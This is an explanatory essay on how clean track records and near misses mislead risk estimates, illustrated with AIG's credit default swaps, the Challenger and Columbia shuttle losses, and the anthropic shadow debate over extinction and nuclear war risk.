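American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance company when it nearly failed in September 2008. Much of the trouble came from a small unit, AIG Financial Products, which sold *credit default swaps*. These contracts work like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults.

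From 1998 the unit sold swaps on many kinds of debt. The ones that ruined it covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds, many of them backed by home loans. Banks divided each pool into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only after all those below it are gone. AIG insured the top layers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, part of the official report on the crisis, quotes a former manager as saying the aim was to make a deal "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium".

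The premium was only about 0.12% of the insured amount a year. At the end of 2007, AIG had insured $78 billion of these mixed CDOs, which would have earned it about $94 million a year at that rate. It eventually lost more than $30 billion on them, or over 300 years of premiums, according to McDonald and Paulson (2014) in *AIG in Hindsight*.

In *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, AIG's chief risk officer explained the company's earlier confidence by describing a model that gave a 99.85% chance of no credit losses on the top layers, even in an economy as bad as the worst since the Second World War (Lewis, 2010). He said that results matched the models' predictions for years. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit, told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose even a dollar. The unit lost $11.5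 billion that year, about twice its total profit from 1994 to 2006.

A figure like 99.85% holds only if the model is right. If there were a 5% chance that the model was wrong, and a 20% chance of serious losses in that case, the total chance of serious losses would be about 1.1%, more than seven times the 0.15% implied by the model. Between the Second World War and 2006, American house prices never fell nationwide by nearly as much as they did afterwards, so the worst recession of that period was a weak test for a product built on mortgages.

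The model also estimated only whether the insured securities would fail to pay. But AIG had promised to hand over *collateral*, cash held as a guarantee, if the securities' market price fell or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. When the mortgage market collapsed, buyers of the swaps demanded this cash long before most of the securities had missed a payment. By 16 September 2008, the day the government stepped in, the unit had handed over $22.4 billion. A separate business that lent out securities and invested the proceeds largely in mortgages lost at least another $21 billion.

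Lewis argued that the top layers were not suffering credit losses and that their prices would have been expected to recover with time. McDonald and Paulson checked this by following the securities that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took over in the rescue. By September 2014 these had suffered permanent write-downs of almost 4%, so the claim that they would pay in full was false. The write-downs were far smaller than the price falls of 2008, and panic may well explain some of the difference. But the rescue also affected how the securities performed, so nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of panic.

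### Whether AIG's good years were relevant

Maurice Greenberg ran AIG until March 2005, and his side blamed his successors. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which argues his case, says "the model worked" from 1987 to 2004, when the unit earned over $5 billion before tax. It quotes the journalist Michael Lewis, who wrote that subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) rose from 2% to 95% of the consumer loan pools AIG insured. Everyone at AIG apparently assumed they were still taking the same kind of risk.

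If those percentages are roughly right, the assumption of exchangeability failed badly. Swaps on European banks' corporate loans performed well, even through the crisis, but their performance did not predict how swaps on subprime mortgages would do. AIG had sold most of its CDO swaps in 2004 and 2005, so those swaps were at most three years old when mortgage prices began to fall in early 2007. If a severe housing slump comes once in 30 years, about 90% of three-year periods will not have one.

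The document is less persuasive when it treats the years before 2005 as proof of good management. AIG had already begun selling protection on subprime mortgages under Greenberg, and it lost its top credit rating after auditors found that it had manipulated its earnings while he was in charge. The early record doesn't show how his team would have handled a housing crash, because none occurred in those years.

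### How clean records attract money

In finance, unlike in the asbestos case, people use a good record to choose where to invest. Suppose 1,000 traders adopt the losing strategy above, and each stops after his first big loss. After five years, about 740 are still trading, with total gains of about 44,000, but the 1,000 traders together have a net loss of about 26,000. Funds that close usually drop out of the databases investors consult, so an investor looking for a steady performer sees mostly the 740 and can't tell from their results that they were lucky. Researchers could still find and question the traders who failed, which they couldn't do after a disaster that left no observers.

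The survivors then receive more money to manage. If a trader's stake doubles after every clean year, he manages 16 times the original amount in the fifth year. He has earned 180 by the end of the fourth year, but a single loss in the fifth costs 4,800. The average dollar therefore earns a much worse return than the average trader's record suggests, because most of the money is added in the later years.

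Bonuses make this worse. With a constant stake, a trader who takes a fifth of each year's profit and never gives any back will have collected 12 after five years without a loss, whatever happens in the sixth. He may sincerely believe that his results come from skill. According to an internal document at Citigroup, which had sold guarantees similar to AIG's, the bank paid its traders for such deals without regard to later losses.

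Whole markets can go through the same selection. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how early CDOs held a mix of assets, including aircraft leases and mobile home loans, some of which did badly in the early 2000s. The industry then turned to mortgages for borrowers with weaker credit, because they seemed to have a good record and paid well. CDO managers soon became the main buyers of the riskier mortgage bonds. Their demand, which was based partly on the record of older mortgages, gave lenders a reason to make worse loans that they would otherwise have had trouble selling.

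### When calm raises the risk

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of stability make a financial system fragile. After a crisis, lenders are cautious and borrowers take on only what they can repay from their income. A few good years make this caution look wasteful, so people start to borrow so much that their income covers only the interest. Eventually some take on debts they can pay only if the assets they bought keep rising in price. A small fall in prices would have done little damage at the beginning, but now it can force many people to sell at once.

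Value-at-risk can produce this result even if nobody becomes overconfident. Suppose a firm always keeps enough capital to cover its value-at-risk:

assets per dollar of capital = 1 ÷ (value-at-risk per dollar of assets)

When markets are volatile, a firm that keeps capital equal to its value-at-risk might estimate that risk at 10 cents per dollar of assets, and so hold $10 of assets for each dollar of capital. If the estimate falls to 5 cents after some calm years, the firm can hold $20. A 6% fall in asset prices would then cost it 120% of its capital, up from 60% before. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov included this kind of response in a 2014 model of a whole economy. They found that when the underlying risks get smaller, firms borrow more, and severe crises can remain about as likely. They called this the "volatility paradox".

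This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because quiet years are still evidence that the system was fairly safe during those years. But they also encourage people to borrow more, so a later fall in prices does more harm than the same fall would have done without the calm before it. A clean record also led people to use more asbestos and leaded petrol, but it did not make a given dose of either more harmful.

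The historical evidence mostly supports Minsky. Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer studied 60 countries over as much as two centuries, and found in 2018 that unusually low volatility makes a later banking crisis more likely, apparently because it encourages lending. But long periods of calm don't always lead to a crisis. Rich countries had hardly any banking crises between 1945 and the early 1970s. Strict rules limited what banks could do in those years, which probably kept firms from responding to the calm by borrowing much more.

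Officials now watch for calm markets combined with high debt. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that markets were surprisingly calm given the uncertain economic outlook. A month later the US Federal Reserve reported that hedge funds' borrowing, relative to their capital, was at or near its highest level since the data began in 2013. In April 2025 American shares fell by about 12% in four trading days after President Trump announced new tariffs, and no financial crisis followed. The absence of a crisis is mildly reassuring, but it is evidence from only one short shock.

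### The chicken and the turkey

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken that expects food whenever it sees the man who feeds it. He has fed it every day of its life, but one day he wrings its neck instead. Taleb retold the story in *The Black Swan* (2007) with a turkey that a butcher feeds for a thousand days. Each meal makes the turkey more confident, so it is most confident just before it is killed for Thanksgiving.

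An obvious objection to the turkey story is that it would rule out learning from experience. If a thousand good days are no evidence about the next one, we also have no reason to expect bread to nourish us or the sun to rise. Russell was raising this general problem, and he concluded that repetition can make an expectation probable but never certain.

The turkey story is more useful as a warning about ignoring other evidence. The turkey went wrong because it knew nothing about why the butcher was feeding it, not because it counted the meals. Someone who had seen the butcher's order book would have expected both the thousand meals and the slaughter, so to them the meals would not have been evidence that the turkey was safe. We have no comparable reason to expect bread to become poisonous, and we know a good deal about why it nourishes us.

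An analyst looking at AIG in 2007 could see roughly what positions it held. Its swaps limited its gain to a small fee, exposed it to a loss hundreds of times larger, and required it to hand over cash if prices fell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that AIG would have had to set aside reserves for ordinary insurance but did not have to for the swaps, and that it set aside nothing for a fall in their value. McDonald and Paulson calculate that AIG's total exposure to property, including the swaps, was almost four times its capital, so a fall of a little over 25% in the value of those holdings would have wiped out that capital. This calculation requires no probability estimate and no past results. LTCM's lenders could have done a similar one if they had insisted on seeing its whole portfolio.

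Some of this may be hindsight. Many banks bought protection because regulators let them hold less capital if they did, so their purchases don't show that they saw the danger. But some people inside AIG did see part of the problem. According to Lewis, his department began to worry about reckless lending and overheated house prices in late 2005, and the unit decided soon afterwards to stop selling new swaps on subprime mortgages, with one exception. It kept the tens of billions of dollars of swaps it had already sold, and hardly hedged them, because it judged the older loans to be sounder.

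The analyst could not have learned from any contract when house prices would fall, and buying protection too early was expensive. Someone who bought protection on mortgage securities in 2004 would have paid fees for about three years without any gain, while the sellers reported a profit every year.

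## The Space Shuttle: near misses counted as successes

By early 1986 NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a vehicle or a crew. Unlike AIG, whose swaps brought in nothing but fees until the mortgage market fell, NASA had plenty of warning. On many flights, hot gas burned rubber seals whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. NASA counted these flights as successes, but each was a *near miss*, an event that could have ended in serious harm and did not.

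On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the Space Shuttle program's 25th flight, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed.

### What 24 flights could show

NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

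The flight record could hardly tell these estimates apart:

chance of 24 safe flights at 1 in 100,000 = 0.99999^24 ≈ 99.98%

chance of 24 safe flights at 1 in 100 = 0.99^24 ≈ 78.6%

likelihood ratio = 99.98 ÷ 78.6 ≈ 1.27

After 24 safe flights, someone who had thought the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 equally likely should have raised the probability of the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. A likelihood ratio of 20 in its favour would have taken about 300 safe flights. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights put the loss rate below about 12%, so the record was also consistent with estimates much worse than the engineers'. A loss is 1,000 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, so the loss of the 25th flight easily outweighed the 24 safe ones.

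For a longer record, Feynman cites the range safety officer's study of other rockets, which found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Leaving out the early flights of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for a mature rocket, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so if each failed once in 50 flights, about one Shuttle flight in 25 would be lost. Even at that rate, the chance of 24 flights without a loss would be about 38%.

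NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster was a stack of steel segments made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Workers joined the segments at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings behind a layer of putty sealed each of these "field joints". At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

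In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly where they had expected it to close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant trouble. Engineers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, disagreed, and in a January 1978 memo they warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". NASA kept the basic design but used thicker shims and larger rings.

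On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring, about 0.28 inches thick, to a depth of 0.053 inches. The rings were not designed to touch hot gas. As the damage recurred, Thiokol calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% in March 1984 and kept flying. In April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches into a primary ring in a different kind of joint, at the rocket's nozzle. That ring had never sealed, and only the backup had held the gas in.

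The field joints had a weaker backup. In December 1982 NASA had stopped classing their second ring as a reliable spare, because the joint could open far enough to leave the ring loose. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at both organisations kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly. After the nozzle failure, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president in July 1985 that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

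### Why a burned seal is not a margin

Before Challenger's launch, officials noted that the worst ring erosion on an earlier flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test. They called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. If a bridge's expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The formula for predicting erosion was also unreliable, since some of the measurements used to fit it were twice the values it predicted.

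He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is slightly too strong, because a roulette player knows the odds, while NASA did not know how often a burned ring would fail. Each safe return was slight evidence that burned rings usually hold, but the burning was much stronger evidence of a flaw. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a sound joint has seal damage from harmless causes on 2% of flights, while a flawed joint has damage on 30%, and one in ten of those damaged flights ends in disaster.

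| What NASA records | Chance if the joint is sound | Chance if it is flawed | Odds of a flaw multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Shuttle returned | 100% | 97% | 0.97 |
| The Shuttle returned with a damaged seal | 2% | 27% | 13.5 |

Both rows describe the same flight, but an observer who records the damage as well as the success should become far more worried, while one who records only the success becomes slightly less worried.

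The damage rate also depends on whether one counts joints or flights. A NASA chart listed erosion in 6 of 171 field joints, or 3.5%. But each Shuttle had six field joints, and the failure of any one could destroy it. NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights, and seven of those 23 flights, or 30%, had erosion, soot or heat damage in at least one field joint. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, no more than about one damaged flight in 30,000 could end in disaster, but seven safe returns with damage ruled out only rates above roughly one in three.

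### The flights missing from the graph

Engineers already had reason to worry about cold launches. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found black soot behind the first O-rings in two field joints, which meant that gas had got past the rings. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, as the joint did at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

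The joint temperature for Challenger's launch was 31°F (about −1°C), 22°F colder than on any earlier flight. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, Thiokol's engineers warned of disaster the night before, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. When the managers reviewed past flights, they compared temperatures only for those with damaged seals. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so the comparison did not suggest that cold mattered.

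The pattern changes when the undamaged flights are included. This table groups the data listed by Simonoff (1999):

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged flights would be about 1 in 250. The undamaged flights were good evidence, because people had taken the recovered boosters apart and inspected the seals, and would almost certainly have found a burned ring. But according to *Case study*, a statistics text on the disaster, the engineers had left these flights out because they thought they contained no information about the effect of temperature.

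A change in leak testing is a possible confounder. In early 1984 NASA doubled the air pressure it used to check the field joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 warmer flights, and only two of those had field-joint damage. The leak test therefore cannot explain the pattern by itself.

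A logistic curve, the standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity such as temperature, summarises the data. Writing p for the chance of damage at each field joint and T for the temperature in °F:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

At 70°F, the formula gives each joint a damage probability p of about 5%, or about 0.3 damaged joints per flight. At 31°F, it gives p of about 82%, or about five damaged joints out of six.

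Damage did not always make a joint fail, so in 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley also estimated how often it would. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at no less than 13% at 31°F and no less than 2% at 60°F. These figures are rough, because no shuttle had flown below 53°F and the analysis had to assume that the same trend continued at lower temperatures. The statisticians also had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which part had failed. But anyone could have plotted the 23 flights on the evening before the launch. If the true risk was 13%, Challenger was likely to return safely, and NASA would then have had a 25th success and a reason to launch in colder weather.

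### How the abnormal became normal

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers examined each new sign of damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable, and then used that level of damage as the standard for judging the next. She called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, managers had neither broken the rules nor knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* calls the underlying mistake the "near miss fallacy", in which people dismiss a warning because it did no immediate harm.

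Vaughan's critics, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, thought she gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Several engineers had never accepted the damage as normal, but their superiors had a launch schedule to keep and the authority to overrule them. Bob Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began an October 1985 report with the word "HELP!" and later testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors.

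The documents support parts of both accounts. Thiokol's engineering analysis in February 1985 called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable", so managers under pressure were not the only people who accepted it. But normalization cannot explain why warnings from people who still saw the danger were lost before they reached senior officials. The analysis that followed the coldest flight was 18 pages long and discussed temperature, but the version that reached the top-level review at NASA headquarters was a single page that did not mention it.

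NASA similarly grew used to foam strikes before the loss of the Shuttle Columbia. Its design rules did not allow debris to hit the vehicle, but insulating foam fell from the fuel tank on most flights, and NASA came to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster, and NASA kept flying. In January 2003 another piece hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, and on 1 February the Shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. Before that flight, NASA had flown 87 times without a loss since Challenger. With a 1 in 100 chance of losing the Shuttle on each flight, the chance of 87 flights in a row without a loss is 42%.

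Harvard Medical School's *Ambiguous Threats* reports that Amy Edmondson, a management professor, teaches the case as an example of "ambiguous risks". The description is fair, because foam is light and many people at NASA did not believe it could break a wing. Investigators settled the matter in July 2003 with an experiment that NASA could have done years earlier. They fired a piece of foam at a wing panel, and it left a large hole.

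### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If that estimate had not changed, the near miss gave them no good reason to take more risk.

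The way a near miss is described can make people more cautious instead of less. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more.

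Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two 1996 hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. Bertha missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no sign that this made people there less willing to evacuate for Fran. Tinsley has argued that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That is a reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't show how often they lead to disasters, because it leaves out the near misses that no disaster followed.

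### When a near miss is good news

A near miss can show that a backup works. The Shuttle's designers expected computers to fail, so they had four main computers run the same program. If one computer's output differed from the others', they excluded it and kept running. A flight that lost one computer and continued normally would have been evidence that the backup worked, and also of how often computers fail.

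The nozzle joint of April 1985 was a partial example of this. According to the NASA chart, the backup ring "sealed effectively", with erosion only a quarter as deep as the estimated safe limit. That was true, but one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. This success was also poor evidence about the field joints, where the gap could widen and leave the backup ring loose.

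Safety researchers call a near miss "resilient" if good preparation prevented the harm and "vulnerable" if luck did. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* objects that these are ways of seeing a near miss more than kinds of near miss. People can describe the same event either way, but what stopped the harm is a fact that engineers can investigate. A near miss counts in favour of safety if a barrier built to stop the harm did so, the damage stayed within limits set before anyone saw it, and the barrier is likely to work in the worst conditions it will meet. On the Shuttle's field joints, NASA set the limits after the damage appeared, and the rubber became less reliable in the cold.

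Engineers can also test a backup deliberately. In May 1980, before the first flight, a review committee asked NASA to test-fire full-size motors at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and to pressurise a case with one of the two O-ring seals removed. NASA answered that its completed and planned tests were enough.

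## Human survival: records that only survivors can keep

After each Shuttle disaster, investigators could examine the wreckage and add the loss to NASA's record. A disaster that killed everyone on Earth would leave nobody to investigate or record it. Some researchers conclude that humanity's long survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity has survived. Critics think this argument makes a mistake about probability.

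*Observer selection* is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to record them. It is an extreme form of survivorship bias. The usual example of survivorship bias is the statistician Abraham Wald's work on damaged bombers in the Second World War, which *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) retells. Wald saw that armour belonged where the returning planes had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not returned. Someone who considered only the returning planes would have added armour where they had holes.

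Wald could allow for the missing bombers because the air force knew how many had taken off, but we have no list of planets whose inhabitants died out.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes us underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters. Suppose there was a probability P that an enormous volcanic eruption would occur during some past period, and a probability Q that humanity would survive it. There are three possible outcomes:

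no eruption: 1 − P

an eruption that humanity survives: P × Q

an eruption that ends humanity: P × (1 − Q)

Survivors can rule out the third, so by Bayes' rule:

chance that the eruption happened, given survival = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. The eruption would have happened on half of all planets like this one, but on only 9% of those with survivors. Survivors who took the frequency in their own past as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

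The gap is smaller for milder disasters. *Why are "observers" ontologically fundamental in these anthropic arguments?*, an online discussion, describes a coin that kills half the people whenever it lands tails. Survivors find that it landed tails a third of the time instead of half. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the gap grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on past frequencies when the event would certainly kill everyone. They call the part of history that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*. Ćirković had already derived the formula in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

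However common 100-kilometre asteroids were, we could never find that one had hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to find it. This problem affects only risks that people estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Astronomers can avoid it by counting asteroids still in orbit, and by estimating the chance of a collision with a passing star from the number of stars nearby, since neither method depends on our having survived.

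### Why survival is still evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The formula takes P as known and gives the chance that a survivor's past contains an eruption. Geologists instead know which eruptions happened and want to find P. They must also take into account that people are more likely to survive where eruptions are rare.

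Suppose humanity has lasted through 11 periods of equal length, and geologists find that one eruption occurred in that time, of a kind that humanity survives 10% of the time. The geologists are considering whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

| What the geologists know | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which value it favours |
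|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a past with a single eruption fits the higher risk better. But hardly anyone would have survived 11 periods at that risk, and this outweighs the shadow. The geologists would have got the same combined factor of 72 by counting eruptions and ignoring survival, because the chance of surviving a single eruption is 10% whichever value is right. Thomas thinks that people who correct for the shadow use the second row but leave out the first.

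He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she has no reason to correct for observer selection. She and a human geologist can know all the same facts about the Earth's history. The only difference is that each knows which one they are, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

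The idea of a shadow gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching no small fish is not evidence of how many are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, once we know that humanity has lasted this long, learning that nothing has wiped it out adds no further evidence. But the fact that humanity has lasted this long is evidence that such disasters are rare.

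The multiplier 1 − d, where d is the detection probability, applies only if somebody will be there to keep a record whatever happens. For a disaster that nobody survives, d is zero, so the formula would give a multiplier of one and survival would not count as evidence of safety. But if there was a 50% chance of such a disaster, there was only a 50% chance that anyone would now have a clean record to look at. The correct multiplier is therefore 0.5, the probability of what we observe.

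### Rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Thomas treats an eruption like a coin toss, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. He admits that this step is controversial. Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and two rules dominate the debate. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the actual observers of some kind, who make up your *reference class*. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for possible worlds that contain more observers.

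Toby Crisford tries both rules in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. With self-indication, the shadow disappears because worlds with fewer catastrophes contain more observers, which cancels the bias in their records. With self-sampling, he can produce the shadow only if there are a great many inhabited planets and the reference class contains only observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. In that case, some planet will have observers at that point no matter how dangerous planets are, so it is no surprise to be among them.

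Crisford finds the second condition arbitrary. It is unclear what the "same point" in history would mean for an alien species, and if the class also includes earlier observers, our survival counts as evidence again. The wider class gives rise to the *doomsday argument*, according to which we are unlikely to be among the very first of all humans and so should expect a short future. Crisford points out that Bostrom, one of the three who proposed the shadow, rejects the doomsday argument because it depends so heavily on the choice of reference class, an objection that also applies to the shadow.

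Defenders of the anthropic shadow argument answer that we have to take our existence as given, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Recent work has not settled the matter. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds that our existence reveals very little about how common life is, only that the chance of observers arising at each suitable site is not much below one divided by the number of sites. Similar reasoning about catastrophes seems to support the anthropic shadow argument, because in a large enough universe somebody survives almost any risk. But *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) concludes that an observer gains information from its own existence, even though it could never have observed its own nonexistence.

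### Two guns

The dispute matters less if one asks what a survivor should do. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford imagines a form of Russian roulette with two guns that look alike. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play a second round, and you can choose either gun.

A player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about 50% of the time, while a player who always switches fires each gun once and survives both only about 0.1% of the time. An outside bettor would therefore back the player who keeps the same gun. But someone who thinks that survival is uninformative has no reason to prefer either gun after the first round, and would switch if offered a penny.

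Jonas Moss had defended the anthropic shadow in the comments on Crisford's essay, arguing that the right probabilities are those conditional on being alive, since a dead player makes no calculations. After considering the example of the two guns, he agreed that it looked incoherent to assume survival when learning about the risk but not when deciding what to do, and he withdrew his defence. He was still uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

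Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still defends the anthropic shadow, but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which would leave at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe is overdue and that a small human action could set it off. This worry relies on the correction that Crisford and Thomas reject. The critics' argument seems stronger, at least for anyone who has to act on the answer. A climate scientist could still have good physical reasons, independent of the shadow, to fear that the Earth is fragile.

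### When the Earth formed

Researchers can also estimate some risks without relying on the disputed inference. Max Tegmark and Bostrom did this in 2005 in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considers disasters that could destroy a planet or even the observable universe. In one of them, *vacuum decay*, empty space drops into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Some people feared that particle colliders might set off such a disaster.

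In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees gave a reason to think particle colliders are safe. Cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues object that the Earth's survival is not reassuring, because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if it had been destroyed.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date instead, because observers could have found that their planet formed early or late. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. For example, if it happened once in 500 million years on average, a planet that formed a billion years later than another would be only about 14% as likely to last long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. According to Thomas's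 account of the method, they combined this date with a model of when planets form and found, with 95% confidence, that such disasters happen no more than once in 2.5 billion years on average.

Thomas thinks the indirect method was unnecessary. He counts the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as a record without vacuum decay and concludes that such disasters are, on average, at least 4.5 billion years apart. He is applying the rule of three to years instead of trials. The two methods' results differ by less than a factor of two, so colliders look safe by either. Even Hut and Rees's critics accept that colliders produce far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does, so colliders could add only slightly to a risk that is already tiny.

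### 200,000 years without extinction

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall made a similar estimate for our species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). They relied on fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. By the rule of three, the yearly risk is probably below about 1 in 67,000.

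They then asked how much of this could be due to observer selection. Perhaps a species needs a long time before any of its members can date fossils, so every species able to ask the question finds a long past. If humans needed 100,000 years to reach that stage, only the later 100,000 would count as evidence, and the limit would rise to 1 in 33,000. If they needed all 200,000, we could learn nothing from the record. The three researchers tried several such models and concluded that the bias was unlikely to change their limits much.

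Thomas objects to the test, not the limits. The test assumes that humans at some point became able to study their past, and he argues that this fact is strong evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes it, the correction disappears and all 200,000 years of human survival count as evidence.

Other species provide a check that does not depend on this argument, because we would be here to find their fossils whether or not they had died out. A mammal species typically lasts roughly a million years. If it had a 1 in 14,000 chance of natural extinction each year, it would last 14,000 years on average. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors found that their limits on the natural extinction rate were consistent with the record of mammals and of other human species.

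These limits cover only hazards that our ancestors faced, such as asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases. People have had nuclear weapons for less than a thousandth of humanity's 200,000 years. The years before and after their invention are therefore not exchangeable, and humanity's long survival is almost no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons.

### Decades without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, rival states have had 77 years to fight a nuclear war with each other. By the rule of three, the chance of such a war has probably averaged less than about 4% a year.

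| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

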